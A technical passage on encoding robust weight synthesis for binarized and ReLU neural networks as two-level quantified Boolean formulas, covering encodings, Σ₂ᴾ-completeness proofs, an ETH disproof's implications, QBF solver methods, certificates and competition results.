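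- **∀W ∃δ,t: φ′**, the negation of the whole sentence. It says that every setting of the weights has an attack, so the answer "false" means that robust weights exist.

The second version has only two blocks, but it can be much harder to solve. *2QBF* (Balabanov, Jiang and colleagues, 2016) traces the difficulty to solvers that use each attack they find to rule out other candidate weights. An attack there includes the intermediate values t as well as δ, so it rules out only weights that produce the same t.

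For the three-input neuron, the unaltered input alone rules out the four weight settings with at most one true weight. If the solver also records the values of g₁, g₂ and g₃, it rules out only one setting, because those values determine every weight through wᵢ = gᵢ ⊕ dᵢ. Agreement gates would have the same effect in the first layer of any binarized network.

Balabanov and colleagues compared the versions on 100 formulas from circuit design. In the two-block form, one CNF solver decided 22 of them and another decided 44. In the three-block form, one of these solvers decided all 100, and so did a solver that works on circuits.

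A circuit format avoids the choice. Jordan, Klieber and Seidl, in *Non-CNF QBF Solving with QCIR*, describe a format in which a file lists the quantified variables and then defines gates by name. The gates need no quantifiers of their own. In QCIR, the complete problem for the three-input neuron is:

```
#QCIR-14
exists(w1, w2, w3)
forall(d1, d2, d3)
output(ok)
g1 = xor(w1, d1)
g2 = xor(w2, d2)
g3 = xor(w3, d3)
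m12 = and(g1, g2)
m13 = and(g1, g3)
m23 = and(g2, g3)
p12 = and(d1, d2)
p13 = and(d1, d3)
p23 = and(d2, d3)
ok = or(m12, m13, m23, p12, p13, p23)
```

The last gate is true if two of the agreement gates are true, which means the label is correct, or if the attacker has flipped two inputs, which exceeds the limit.

Conversion to CNF hides this kind of structure. If d₁ and d₂ are both true, the gate "ok" is true whatever the weights are, so a circuit solver can stop. In the three-block CNF, a solver still has to find values for the remaining gate variables before every clause is true. Jordan and colleagues explain that a circuit solver can keep two copies of each gate variable, one existential and one universal, so that it recognizes both true and false results early. The conversion also makes files longer. One of their formulas, from a search for reductions between computational problems,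 has 75 quantified variables in QCIR and 1,759 in QDIMACS.

### Several training examples

All the examples in a list can share one set of perturbation variables, because a condition holds for every δ on each example separately exactly when it holds on all the examples for every δ. The attacker needs only one failure and can choose δ to suit the weakest example.

The intermediate values differ between examples, so each example needs its own copy of the network, with the same weights but separate auxiliary variables. The attack formula contains all N copies and one additional clause, q₁ ∨ … ∨ q_N, where qₛ means "copy s gives a wrong label". For inputs made of bits, the copies can share the agreement gates of the first layer, because the original bits are constants and every copy uses either wⱼ ⊕ dⱼ or its negation. The copies are separate from the first counter onwards.

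Narodytska and colleagues use the same layout with known weights to ask whether a single perturbation can fool a network on at least a given fraction of a set of images. Their formula has one perturbation, one copy of the network per image, and a counter over the variables qₛ.

Shared perturbation variables are enough when every example must be classified correctly, but a formula that tolerates some errors needs separate variables for each example. Suppose a designer requires only one correct label out of three. Take the neuron with weights (+,+,+) and the examples (+,+,−), (+,−,+) and (−,+,+), all labelled +. Each example has a sum of 1, and flipping either of its + entries gives a wrong label. Any single flip shared by all three examples makes two labels wrong but raises the third example's sum to 3, so the requirement appears to be met. An attacker who can choose a different flip for each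 example can make all three labels wrong, which violates the requirement.

One copy of the network is also enough if the attacker chooses the example. The ∀ block then includes about log₂ N extra bits for the example's index, and a circuit looks up the corresponding image and label.

### Pixels with 256 levels

So far each input has been a single bit, but an 8-bit pixel has a level v from 0 to 255. The simplest solution is to reduce it to one bit before the rest of the network. Narodytska and colleagues did this by adding two layers that normalize each grey pixel and take its sign, which lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point in their experiments. This amounts to comparing each pixel with a threshold. If the threshold is 128 and the attacker can move a pixel by three levels, a pixel at 130 can end up on either side and needs one variable, while a pixel at 200 remains a constant.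 All the pixels near their thresholds can flip at once, so the formula doesn't need a counter to limit the number of flips. For photographs of traffic signs, Cheng and colleagues used three Boolean variables per pixel, which kept slightly more detail.

Jia and Rinard encode whole numbers with a "thermometer". If a pixel can range from level a to level b, it gets b − a variables, and its level is a plus the number of true ones. A pixel at 100 that can move by two levels becomes

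v = 98 + t₁ + t₂ + t₃ + t₄.

The range itself limits the attacker. It can also stop at 0 and 255, so that the altered image remains valid. Clauses of the form tᵢ ∨ ¬tⱼ for i < j make the true variables come first, so that each level has only one representation. In the ∃∀ formula, these clauses go into the premise because they restrict the attacker. Leaving them out would not change the answer, because every setting of the four variables gives a permitted level.

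When examples share a perturbation, the variables encode the change in each pixel instead of its level, and each image needs its own check that its pixels stay within range. A single premise requiring all the images to stay within range would be too strict. If a pixel is black in one image and white in another, no change to it is valid in both, so the premise would rule out perturbations that the attacker could use on one image alone.

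Unknown weights complicate the first layer. When the weights are known, the constant part of the pixel, 98 in the example, simply shifts the neuron's threshold. When they are unknown, its contribution depends on the sign of the weight. Suppose that the network reads level v as 2v − 255, so that black is −255 and white is +255. The pixel then acts like 255 one-bit inputs with a common weight w, of which v are true. For the pixel in the example, 98 of these bits are always true, 153 are always false and four are open. Counting "true" as 1, the number of agreements is

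98 + 55 · (¬w) + (w ↔ t₁) + (w ↔ t₂) + (w ↔ t₃) + (w ↔ t₄).

The neuron now compares a sum with integer coefficients to its threshold, which is a pseudo-Boolean constraint. A sequential counter can encode this constraint by counting ¬w 55 times. Some solvers also accept such constraints directly.

Pixels can also be encoded as ordinary binary numbers. Each pixel then always has eight variables, whose agreement gates are counted 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128 times. This encoding doesn't limit the attacker, so the premise must compare the altered pixel with the original. A thermometer encoding uses fewer variables as long as the attacker can move a pixel by at most three levels in either direction.

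Jia and Rinard simplified the encoding further by making the network round its inputs to coarse steps, slightly wider than the range over which an attacker can change a pixel. For MNIST, they used a step of 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.3 in either direction. A range of width 0.6 lets a pixel round to at most two values, so each pixel needs one variable or none. The rounding had no noticeable effect on test accuracy for the few step sizes they checked. For CIFAR-10, where the attacks are smaller, they used a step of about 16 of the 255 levels.

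## How hard the question is in theory

Complexity theorists compare problems using reductions. A reduction from problem A to problem B is a polynomial-time procedure that turns every instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer, so any method for solving B also solves A. Polynomial time means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the instance. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and complete for the class if it is also a member. SAT is complete for NP, and 2QBF with ∃ first is complete for Σ₂ᴾ.

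For ReLU classifiers, Marro and Lombardi proved that the second quantifier moves the problem up a class, even with only one example to protect:

| Problem | Given | Question | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | The weights | Does some allowed change alter the label? | NP-complete |
| Certification | The weights | Does the label stay the same under every allowed change? | coNP-complete |
| Robust weight synthesis | The architecture | Are there weights for which the label stays the same under every allowed change? | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |

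### Attacking a fixed network

An instance of the attack problem consists of a ReLU classifier, an input x and a radius ε. The answer is "yes" if some input within L∞ distance ε of x gets a different label from x. For the problem to be in NP, every "yes" answer must have a short proof. The differently labeled input can serve as this proof only if it has a short description, so Marro and Lombardi assume finite precision, meaning that every input takes the same number of bits and different inputs are at least some distance μ apart. Image files and floating-point numbers meet this condition, but the set of all fractions between 0 and 1 does not.

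The hardness proof reduces 3-SAT to the attack problem. 3-SAT is SAT for CNF formulas with at most three literals per clause. Given such a formula R with n variables, the proof builds a network with n inputs. The original input is the centre point (½, …, ½) and ε is ½, so the attacker can reach every point whose entries all lie between 0 and 1. An entry above ½ stands for "true" and any other entry for "false".

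The network first turns each entry z into an exact 0 or 1, using two ReLUs:

step(z) = (ReLU(z − ½) − ReLU(z − ½ − μ)) / μ.

If the inputs move in steps of μ = 0.1, an entry of 0.5 gives 0 and an entry of 0.6 gives (0.1 − 0)/0.1 = 1. An entry of 0.55 would give ½, which is neither true nor false, but finite precision excludes it. Logic is then simple arithmetic. "Not p" is 1 − p, "p and q" is a step that switches on when p + q reaches 2, and "p or q" is a step that switches on when p + q reaches 1. (The paper prints a threshold of 0 for "or", apparently a misprint, since every "or" would then be true.)

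With these parts, a ReLU network can evaluate R. It outputs label 1 if the entries satisfy R and the input is not the centre, and label 0 otherwise. Excluding the centre gives the original input label 0 without losing any solutions, because the corner (0, …, 0) represents the same assignment. An attack therefore exists exactly when R is satisfiable, so the attack problem is NP-complete and its complement, certification, is coNP-complete.

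### From a quantified formula to a network

The proof for robust weight synthesis uses nearly the same network, but some of the variables become parameters. It starts from the formula

**∃u ∀v: ¬R(u, v)**

where u and v are lists of Boolean variables and R is again a CNF with at most three literals per clause. Stockmeyer showed in 1976 that deciding such formulas is Σ₂ᴾ-complete. The formula for binarized networks in the previous section, ∃W ∀δ,t: ¬φ′, has the same shape. There, a network problem became a 2QBF. Marro and Lombardi go in the opposite direction and turn an arbitrary 2QBF into a network problem:

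1. Each variable in u becomes a parameter of the network. A "validity function", which is part of the instance, accepts only the values 0 and 1.
2. Each variable in v becomes an input, which counts as true above ½ and false otherwise.
3. The original input is again (½, …, ½), with ε = ½.
4. With parameters θ, the network gives input z the label 1 if z is not the centre and R(θ, v) is true for the v that z stands for. Otherwise it gives label 0.

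The theorem concerns whether there are parameters that are both valid and robust, meaning that every input within distance ε gets the same label as the original input. The definition printed in the paper instead requires only that the parameters be robust if they are valid, so any invalid parameters would satisfy it. The proofs use "valid and robust", which is the sensible reading.

The reduction must make the formula true exactly when robust weights exist. Suppose first that the formula is true, with witness u*. Setting θ = u* is valid because u* consists of zeros and ones. Since R(u*, v) is false for every v, every input the attacker can reach gets label 0, the same label as the centre, so the network is robust.

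Suppose some valid θ makes the network robust. The entries of θ are zeros and ones, so θ is also an assignment to u. The centre has label 0, so by robustness every other input in reach also has label 0. Each assignment v corresponds to a corner of the cube. Since a corner is not the centre, label 0 there means R(θ, v) is false. This holds for every v, so θ is a witness for the formula.

Building the network takes polynomial time, so robust weight synthesis is Σ₂ᴾ-hard. It is also in Σ₂ᴾ because it has ∃∀ form, so it is Σ₂ᴾ-complete.

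Two formulas with one variable of each kind illustrate the reduction. For R = (u ∨ v) ∧ (u ∨ ¬v), θ = 0 is robust because one of the clauses fails whatever v is. θ = 1 is not robust, because both clauses hold and every input except the centre gets label 1. For R = (u ∨ ¬v) ∧ (¬u ∨ v), which is true when u and v are equal, neither parameter is robust, because the attacker can defeat θ = 1 with an input of 0.8 and θ = 0 with an input of 0.2.

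The second formula also shows why the proof needs the validity function. If θ could be ½, the literals u and ¬u would each contribute ½. When v is true, the first clause would add up to ½ + 0, which is below the threshold of 1, and when v is false, the same would happen in the second clause. Every input would then get label 0. The network would be robust even though the 2QBF is false, so the reduction would give the wrong answer.

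### Which networks the theorem covers

The parameters in this construction are a small part of the network. Each one acts as a bias shared by some of the neurons, and all the other weights are fixed. If the designer could set every weight and bias, a single example would be easy, because a classifier that always outputs that example's label would pass. The hardness on a single example therefore comes from the restrictions on the parameters. For an ordinary architecture with all its weights free, the interesting problem has several examples with different labels, and the theorem doesn't establish how hard that problem is.

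It covers the stricter definition of robustness, which requires the correct label. The centre gets label 0 for every valid θ, so if 0 is the correct label, a label is unchanged exactly when it is correct.

A similar construction works for binarized networks. A one-bit weight on a constant input of +1 produces its own value, so it can serve as a variable in u. A neuron that receives three literals and outputs + when their sum is at least −1 computes their OR, since the sum is −3 only when all three are false. With m clauses, a neuron that outputs + when the clause outputs add up to m computes the AND, and a final neuron reverses the sign. If the attacker may flip any number of input bits and the correct label is +, robust weights exist exactly when ∃u ∀v: ¬R(u, v) is true. Robust weight synthesis for binarized networks is therefore also Σ₂ᴾ-complete, at least if the designer may leave out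 connections and fix most of the weights in advance.

Finite precision matters less than the proof suggests. Wurm builds a ReLU network for a CNF that works on all real inputs. In place of the steep step, the literal "z is true" has the value

2 · ReLU(z − ½) − 2 · ReLU(z − 1),

which rises from 0 at z = ½ to 1 at z = 1 and then stays there. A mirrored expression handles the negated literal. Each clause adds up its literals and caps the sum at 1, and the output is the total over all clauses. For a formula with n variables and m clauses this takes 4n + 2m + 1 neurons, or 1,201 for 100 variables and 400 clauses.

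Wurm proves that the total at any real input is at most the number of clauses that the rounded input satisfies. If some of the variables are fixed at 0 or 1, the largest total is m when the rest of the formula is satisfiable, and at most m − 1 when it isn't. We can treat the fixed variables as parameters and give label 1 to every total above m − ½. The network then gives the correct label 0 on every input exactly when the parameters are a witness, so the hardness result also holds for real-valued inputs. Real-valued weights, however, can change the complexity class.

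Marro and Lombardi also extend both theorems from L∞ to the other Lᵖ distances. Under these distances, the attacker may be unable to reach the corners of the cube, but the argument still works because points closer to the centre represent the same assignments.

### Broken defences

A completeness theorem describes the worst case. It implies that a fast method for every instance is unlikely, but does not show how often hard instances occur. Marro and Lombardi state that they chose their networks without considering how likely such networks are in practice. They consider average-case results important but very difficult to obtain, because such results require assumptions about the training data.

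They still think the theorem helps explain why other researchers keep breaking new defences soon after publication. One of their examples is defensive distillation, which trains a network on the softened outputs of another; Carlini and Wagner broke it in 2016. Over the next few years, researchers also defeated ensembles of weak defences, defences that adapt to each input, and ten methods for detecting adversarial examples.

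Marro and Lombardi argue that the proof depends on two features that real networks share. Networks can compute functions as complicated as Boolean formulas, and a defence must hold for all perturbations while an attack needs only one. They add that the same difference in quantifiers matters in practice elsewhere, since ∃∀ formulas are much harder for solvers than SAT formulas.

Marro and Lombardi's own experiments are a reason for caution about predicting practical difficulty from worst-case complexity classes. The attack problem is NP-complete, but it was close to easy on most of the networks they tried. They ran seven simple attack methods on small networks, with about 2,000 to 80,000 parameters, and compared the results with those of an exact solver. The closest adversarial example that the simple methods found was on average 4.09% farther away than the true closest one for MNIST and 2.21%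 farther for CIFAR-10. A faster version of the same methods did about as well and took around eight hours on one desktop computer. The comparison leaves out the cases where the exact solver did not find the optimum, 12% for MNIST and 16% for CIFAR-10, and these may be harder.

There are also simpler explanations for why the defences were broken. Testing a network against known attacks doesn't prove that it will resist new ones, however hard it is to find robust weights. Marro and Lombardi also list advantages of the attacker that don't depend on their theorem. An attacker can query the finished network and concentrate on one input, while the defender has to protect many inputs without losing much accuracy. For example, a defence called MagNet relied on a model of what genuine images look like, and Carlini and Wagner searched for altered images that the model accepted as genuine.

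The chosen architecture may also have no robust weights, or the weights may fail on new examples, as the results on narrow networks and on generalization show. A faster search wouldn't help in either case.

The theorem assumes the worst-case architecture, whereas a real designer can pick one that makes the problem easier. Marro and Lombardi cite a 2019 result by Awasthi and colleagues on classifiers that compare a quadratic polynomial with a threshold. A polynomial-time algorithm either proves such a classifier robust or finds an adversarial example. The theorem also applies only to defences built into the weights during training, so it doesn't cover Marro and Lombardi's own method, Counter-Attack, which checks each input when the network is in use.

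The theorem is good evidence that no general method can always find robust weights quickly when they exist, but it is weak evidence about why any particular defence failed.

### Replacing the 2QBF with a SAT formula

SAT solvers are much more mature than solvers for quantified formulas, so it would be convenient to translate every 2QBF into a SAT formula. If this could always be done in polynomial time, NP would equal Σ₂ᴾ. These classes are the first two levels of the polynomial hierarchy, in which each further level allows one more alternation between ∃ and ∀. If two neighbouring levels were equal, all the higher ones would equal them too, which is called a "collapse" of the hierarchy. Most complexity theorists believe that all the levels are different.

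No program can turn every ∃∀ formula into a SAT formula with the same answer in polynomial time unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses to its first level. If one could, a satisfying assignment of the SAT formula would be a short, quickly checkable proof that the 2QBF is true, so every problem in Σ₂ᴾ would belong to NP. The time limit is essential because a tiny SAT formula with the right answer always exists, either a plainly true one or a plainly false one, but the program would have to solve the 2QBF to output the correct one.

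The obvious translation makes one copy of the condition for each perturbation, with the same weights in every copy. For the three-input neuron and one flip, this gave four conditions on the weights. If the attacker may flip at most k of the n bits, with k fixed, the number of copies grows roughly as nᵏ, which is polynomial, so robust weight synthesis is in NP. Its membership in Σ₂ᴾ matters when the perturbation set grows exponentially with input size, as it does when every pixel may change a little.

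This exception is of limited practical use, since even three flips in a 784-bit image require tens of millions of copies of the network.

A designer could instead keep the attacker's variables out of the formula and call an exact certifier to check proposed weights. Wurm shows a limit to this approach in a proof about detecting backdoors. That problem is Σ₂ᴾ-complete, so it can't be reduced to polynomially many certification queries unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. The argument depends only on the complexity class, so it also applies to robust weight synthesis. A polynomial-time procedure that can query a perfect certifier can solve only problems in the class Δ₂ᴾ. Swapping the "yes" and "no" answers of a problem in Δ₂ᴾ gives another problem in Δ₂ᴾ. If the class contained all of Σ₂ᴾ, the order of the two quantifiers would therefore no longer matter, and the hierarchy would collapse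 to its second level. Unless that happens, any loop that alternates between proposing weights and certifying them needs more than polynomially many rounds, or very hard computation between rounds, on some instances.

All of this assumes that P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, is different from NP. If the two were equal, certification would take polynomial time. Any proposed weights could then be checked quickly for robustness, which would put robust weight synthesis in NP and hence in P.

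### The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

P ≠ NP would not rule out an algorithm for 3-SAT that is slower than polynomial but still far faster than trying all 2ⁿ assignments. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is the stronger assumption that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps on some formulas with n variables. Assuming ETH, researchers have proved that many other problems also take exponential time.

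The hypothesis is false. OpenAI announced the disproof on 26 October 2026 in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. An internal Claude model had independently found a similar algorithm ten days earlier, and Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) describes it. Both algorithms count a formula's satisfying assignments and so also determine whether it has any. Both companies produced formal versions for the proof checker Lean.

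Popular AI (2026), in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm. Apart from constant factors in the exponent, it is 2 to the power

n · log log n / √(log n).

The Lean version proves a slightly weaker bound, in which the factor log log n is squared. Both exponents eventually fall below any fixed fraction of n, which is enough to refute the hypothesis. But both running times grow faster than any polynomial, so the result doesn't settle whether P equals NP, as Popular AI explains.

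The disproof of the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) removes the support it gave to two lower bounds. ETH implied that 2QBF takes exponential time, because a 3-SAT formula is a 2QBF with an empty ∀ block. It implied the same for attacking ReLU networks, because Marro and Lombardi's reduction turns n variables into n inputs.

A subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT would not affect the completeness theorems, because their proofs are reductions, which don't rely on any assumption about running times. The argument against a SAT translation would also still hold, since it assumes only that the polynomial hierarchy does not collapse, and such an algorithm would not make it collapse.

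The new algorithm could also help decide a 2QBF. Once the weights have values, the attack formula is an ordinary SAT problem, and the usual conversion can limit each clause to three literals. With p one-bit weights and q variables in the ∀ block, we could try all 2ᵖ weight settings and run the algorithm on each. This would lower the exponent in the running time from p + q to p plus a term that grows more slowly than q. A network with 1,000 one-bit weights would still need up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ runs.

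Even the speedup on the attacker's side is doubtful, because q includes the auxiliary variables. Trying every perturbation directly takes 2ᵈ runs of the network, where d counts only the perturbation bits. If the counters and gates make q grow as d², the new algorithm is slower than trying every perturbation.

The argument for the case P = NP does not carry over to the new subexponential algorithm, so it does not show that faster certification would also speed up the search for weights. The argument writes the certification procedure into a SAT formula with about as many variables as the procedure has steps. If the number of steps is polynomial, the formula has a manageable size. The new algorithm's number of steps grows faster than any polynomial, and solving the resulting formula would take longer than trying all the weights.

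2QBF can also be reduced to counting satisfying assignments, as Toda proved in 1991 for every problem in the polynomial hierarchy. But when the two blocks are of similar size, the usual reduction at least squares the number of variables, which increases the running time by far more than the new algorithm reduces it. None of these approaches turns the disproof into a subexponential algorithm for 2QBF, though the disproof doesn't rule one out.

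For formulas of realistic size, the algorithm has no advantage even on plain SAT. With n equal to one million, base-2 logarithms and a constant factor of 1, the exponent above is still 0.97n. Using the parameters in OpenAI's manuscript, Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the version with the best bound is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. This includes every formula that fits in the memory of any computer.

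## How solvers decide the formula

SAT solvers accept only existential quantifiers, so every method for deciding ∃W ∀δ,t: ¬φ′ must handle the attacker's universally quantified variables, δ and t, in some other way. A method can write out all the attacker's moves in advance, find the important ones by trial and error, or search the quantified formula directly. *QBF Solving by Counterexample-guided Expansion* (2016) dates the first complete QBF solver to 1998, and both expansion and clause learning for QBF to 2002.

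### Full expansion

Full expansion is the translation into SAT from the previous section, which makes one copy of the network for each perturbation. For the three-input neuron with one flip, the copies are the four majority conditions. The perturbation is constant within each copy, so each agreement gate in the first layer simplifies to wⱼ or ¬wⱼ.

Expansion returns either weights or a standard SAT proof that none exist, but it is practical only for small perturbation sets. A solver can also expand a few variables at a time, but each expansion doubles the part of the formula that depends on that variable. Bloqqer and HQSpre, two programs that simplify a formula before a solver starts, combine this partial expansion with eliminating other variables (Heisinger, Pulina and Seidl, 2026, *The QBF Gallery 2023*).

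### The counterexample-guided loop

Often a few perturbations are enough to rule out all the bad weights. Janota and Marques-Silva's 2QBF algorithm of 2011 looks for such perturbations with two SAT solvers, one for the designer and one for the attacker:

1. The designer's solver looks for weights that give the correct labels under every perturbation found so far. At the start there are none, so any weights will do. If no weights work, the formula is false.
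2. The attacker's solver treats these weights as constants and tries to solve the attack formula. If it has no solution, the formula is true and the weights are a witness.
3. Otherwise, the solution contains a perturbation δ* that defeats the weights. The designer's formula gains a new copy of the network for each example, with the perturbation fixed at δ*, and the loop returns to step 1.

Step 2 is certification. Only δ* goes back to the designer's solver, not the intermediate values t that came with it. The new copy recomputes those values for whatever weights the solver tries next, so one counterexample rules out every weight setting that fails under δ*. This avoids the weakness that Balabanov and colleagues found in solvers for the two-block CNF.

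Armando Solar-Lezama developed the same loop for program synthesis. A programmer leaves gaps in a program, and the loop searches for a way to fill them so that the program meets its specification on every input. The gaps correspond to the network's weights, and the program's inputs correspond to the perturbations.

### A run on the three-input neuron

In case (a), the example (+,+,+) has label +, (−,−,−) has label −, and the attacker may flip one input. Reversing all the inputs reverses the neuron's output, so any flip that makes the neuron misclassify one example also makes it misclassify the other. It is therefore enough to consider (+,+,+).

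| Round | Candidate weights | Counterexample | Settings removed | Settings left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−,+,+) | (+,−,+), from flipping x₂ | (−,+,+), (+,+,−), (−,+,−), (−,−,−) | (+,−,+), (+,−,−), (−,−,+), (+,+,+) |
| 2 | (+,−,+) | (−,+,+), from flipping x₁ | (+,−,+), (+,−,−) | (−,−,+), (+,+,+) |
| 3 | (+,+,+) | none | none | (−,−,+), (+,+,+) |

In round 1, the candidate (−,+,+) gives the altered input (+,−,+) a sum of −1 − 1 + 1 = −1, which is the wrong sign. The new constraint requires at least two weights to agree with (+,−,+), and four of the eight settings fail it. The counterexample in round 2 also rules out four settings, but two of those, (+,+,−) and (−,−,−), had already been ruled out.

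In round 3, the attacker's solver finds no attack on (+,+,+), so the formula is true. If the designer's solver had proposed the other remaining setting, (−,−,+), the unaltered input would have been a counterexample, and the loop would have needed a fourth round. In this run, the designer's formula needed copies for only two of the four perturbations.

### How many rounds the loop needs

The loop always ends. If δ* defeats the candidate W, then δ* is a new counterexample, because W satisfies the constraints for all earlier perturbations. The copy for δ* excludes W, so the designer's solver never proposes W again. The number of counterexamples is therefore at most the number of perturbations or the number of weight settings, whichever is smaller. The round after the last counterexample gives the answer.

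For case (a), the smaller number is four. A neuron with 784 one-bit inputs has 2⁷⁸⁴ weight settings, but the loop finds at most 785 counterexamples if the attacker can flip no more than one input.

The loop is slow when both numbers are large and each counterexample removes few settings. For example, Marro and Lombardi's reduction turns the formula ∃u ∀v: u ≠ v into a network with n one-bit parameters u that misclassifies an input v exactly when v = u. No setting of u is robust, because the attacker can always choose v = u. But each counterexample removes only one setting, so the loop has to find all 2ⁿ of them (1,048,576 for n = 20) before it can return "false".

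Every counterexample also makes the designer's problem larger. With ten examples, 100 counterexamples add 1,000 copies of the network, all with the same weights. Adding copies only for the examples that failed saves space but can lead to more rounds. The solver doesn't have to start over each round, because the loop only adds constraints, so everything the solver has learned remains valid.

Memory can therefore become a limit. The solver RAReQS applies this loop recursively to formulas with any number of quantifier blocks. In the tests by Heisinger and colleagues, it solved 65 formulas with 8 GB of memory and 73 with 100 GB. CAQE, which won the same track, did not solve more formulas with the extra memory. It also learns from counterexamples, but keeps a separate SAT formula for each quantifier block instead of copying the whole condition.

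### Clause learning

DepQBF searches the quantified formula directly, the way a SAT solver searches an ordinary one. It sets variables roughly in the order of their quantifiers and records the cause of each dead end as a new clause.

Suppose that in case (a) it has chosen w₁ = + and w₂ = −, and the attacker flips only x₁. Neither of the first two inputs now agrees with its weight, so the label is wrong whatever w₃ is. With "true" for + and for a flip, the recorded clause is

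¬w₁ ∨ w₂ ∨ ¬d₁ ∨ d₂ ∨ d₃.

The solver may delete the attacker's literals from any clause in an ∃∀ formula, which here leaves ¬w₁ ∨ w₂. This step, called universal reduction, turns a failure under one perturbation into a constraint on the weights alone.

The shorter clause rules out two weight settings, (+,−,+) and (+,−,−). The copy of the neuron for the same flip rules out four, but a copy of a large network takes far more space than a clause.

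Copies also handle interchangeable neurons better than learned clauses do. Swapping two hidden neurons, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change what a network computes. A layer of ten neurons can be arranged in 3,628,800 ways. A counterexample to one arrangement is a counterexample to all of them, so the new copy excludes them all. A learned clause refers to particular weights, so a solver may have to learn similar clauses for other arrangements. The designer's SAT solver has the same problem within its own search.

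A QBF solver must also learn from failed attacks. When every clause is true, DepQBF records the values that made them true as a "cube", an "and" of literals, and tries another attack. In the neuron, for example, if w₁ and w₂ are both + and the attacker doesn't change x₁ or x₂, the label is correct whether or not the attacker changes the third input. A solver that works on the circuit can record just those four values. The solver has proved the formula true once its cubes show that, for some weight setting, every attack fails.

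### Building an attack function

CADET, which solves only 2QBF formulas, works on the version ∀W ∃δ,t: φ′, which states that every weight setting has an attack. It tries to build functions that compute δ and t from W.

CADET starts with the variables whose values the clauses already determine. In the network that fails when v equals u, the clauses (uᵢ ∨ ¬vᵢ) and (¬uᵢ ∨ vᵢ) force each vᵢ to equal uᵢ. It can therefore derive the function v = u in n steps, while the loop needed 2ⁿ counterexamples.

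In most networks, the weights don't determine the attack, so CADET has to choose part of the function from weights to attacks and then work out the consequences. Auxiliary variables cause little difficulty, since their equations determine them once δ is a function of W. If for some weights the clauses force a variable to be both true and false, CADET learns a clause from the conflict and revises its choices. It stops when it has a function that works for all weights, or when it finds robust weights, which no attack defeats.

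### Checking the answer

When the answer is "true", a designer can check the weights by using a SAT solver to produce a proof that the attack formula has no solution. The proof is a list of clauses that ends in a contradiction, where each clause follows from earlier ones by a simple rule.

For the neuron with weights (+,+,+), a wrong label requires at least two flips, which gives the clauses (d₁ ∨ d₂), (d₁ ∨ d₃) and (d₂ ∨ d₃). The limit of one flip gives (¬d₁ ∨ ¬d₂), (¬d₁ ∨ ¬d₃) and (¬d₂ ∨ ¬d₃). Combining (d₁ ∨ d₂) with (¬d₁ ∨ ¬d₃) gives d₂ ∨ ¬d₃, and combining that with (d₂ ∨ d₃) gives d₂. The limit then forces ¬d₁ and ¬d₃, which contradicts (d₁ ∨ d₃).

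Yang and colleagues extended a proof checker to work directly with binarized neurons, as their solver does. On their robustness benchmarks, they certified 99% of the cases with no attack, compared with 62% for the best earlier method. While developing the checker, they found a bug in their solver.

The answer "false" needs a different kind of evidence: a strategy that gives a successful attack for every weight setting. Consider the three-input neuron with the single example (+,+,+), label +, and up to two flips. The following strategy defeats all eight settings:

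- If the weights give (−,−,+) the label −, flip x₁ and x₂.
- Otherwise, flip x₃, which produces (+,+,−).

Since (+,+,−) is (−,−,+) with every sign flipped, the neuron gives the two inputs opposite labels, and one of those labels is wrong. To check any strategy, we insert it into the attack formula as a circuit and use a SAT solver to search for weights against which the strategy fails. If there are none, the strategy is correct.

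The counterexample-guided loop provides such a strategy automatically. The attacker tries the perturbations on the list in order and uses the first one that works. The rest of the certificate is the proof, from the designer's SAT solver, that no weights withstand every perturbation on the list. The list can be much longer than necessary. In the example, it has 2ⁿ entries, but the function v = u is enough. *Solving QBF by Abstraction* (Hecking-Harbusch and Tentrup, 2016) describes how to extract strategies as Boolean functions from a solver that learns from counterexamples.

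Small attack circuits cannot exist for every false formula unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses to its second level. If every false formula had one, "this formula is false" would be equivalent to "there exists a small circuit whose attack succeeds against all weights". That statement has ∃∀ form, so the order of the quantifiers would no longer matter. A true formula always has a short witness, the robust weights, but the proof that no attack succeeds against them may be exponentially long.

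Many QBF solvers don't produce certificates. In the 2016 edition of the main competition for QBF solvers, the best solver decided 640 of 825 formulas, while the best certifying tool produced certified answers for 309 of the same 825 (Pulina and Seidl, *The 2016 and 2017 QBF Solvers Evaluations (QBFEVAL’16 and QBFEVAL’17)*).

This gap is serious because solvers make mistakes. In Peyrer and Pulina (2026), *The QBF Gallery 2026*, 13 solver configurations reported that a formula about the game Connect Four was true and six that it was false. A certificate from DepQBF showed that it was true, and the organizers disqualified the six that had answered false. A designer would discover a wrong "true" by certifying the weights, but a wrong "false" with no certificate could lead the designer to abandon an architecture that has robust weights.

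### Competition results

The call for the QBF Gallery (2026) announced a separate track for 2QBF, but the event did not include one. QBFEVAL held 2QBF tracks in 2016 and 2017, and QBFLIB's *QBF Evaluation 2018* (2018) lists another. The 2017 track had 384 ∀∃ formulas, with a limit of 15 minutes each. Pulina and Seidl took 143 of them from the harder formulas of earlier competitions, 166 from QBFLIB formulas that no competition had used, and 75 from new submissions. The new 2QBF families came from Boolean function and controller synthesis, program sketching, and generators of hard random formulas.

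| Solver | Method | Solved, out of 384 |
|---|---|---|
| GhostQ with preprocessing | Search, with additional learning from counterexamples | 246 |
| CADET | Building functions | 241 |
| CAQE | Counterexamples, with a SAT formula for each block | 230 |
| RAReQS | Counterexample-guided loop | 229 |
| DepQBF with preprocessing | Clause and cube learning | 207 |
| DepQBF alone | Clause and cube learning | 74 |
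| All solvers together | | 343 |

Together, the solvers decided 97 more formulas than the winning solver did alone, so trying several methods on the same problem is worthwhile. CADET was the fastest solver on 38% of the formulas that at least one solver decided. Preprocessing and learning from counterexamples both helped. GhostQ solved only 76 formulas without preprocessing, and 185 with preprocessing but without learning from counterexamples.

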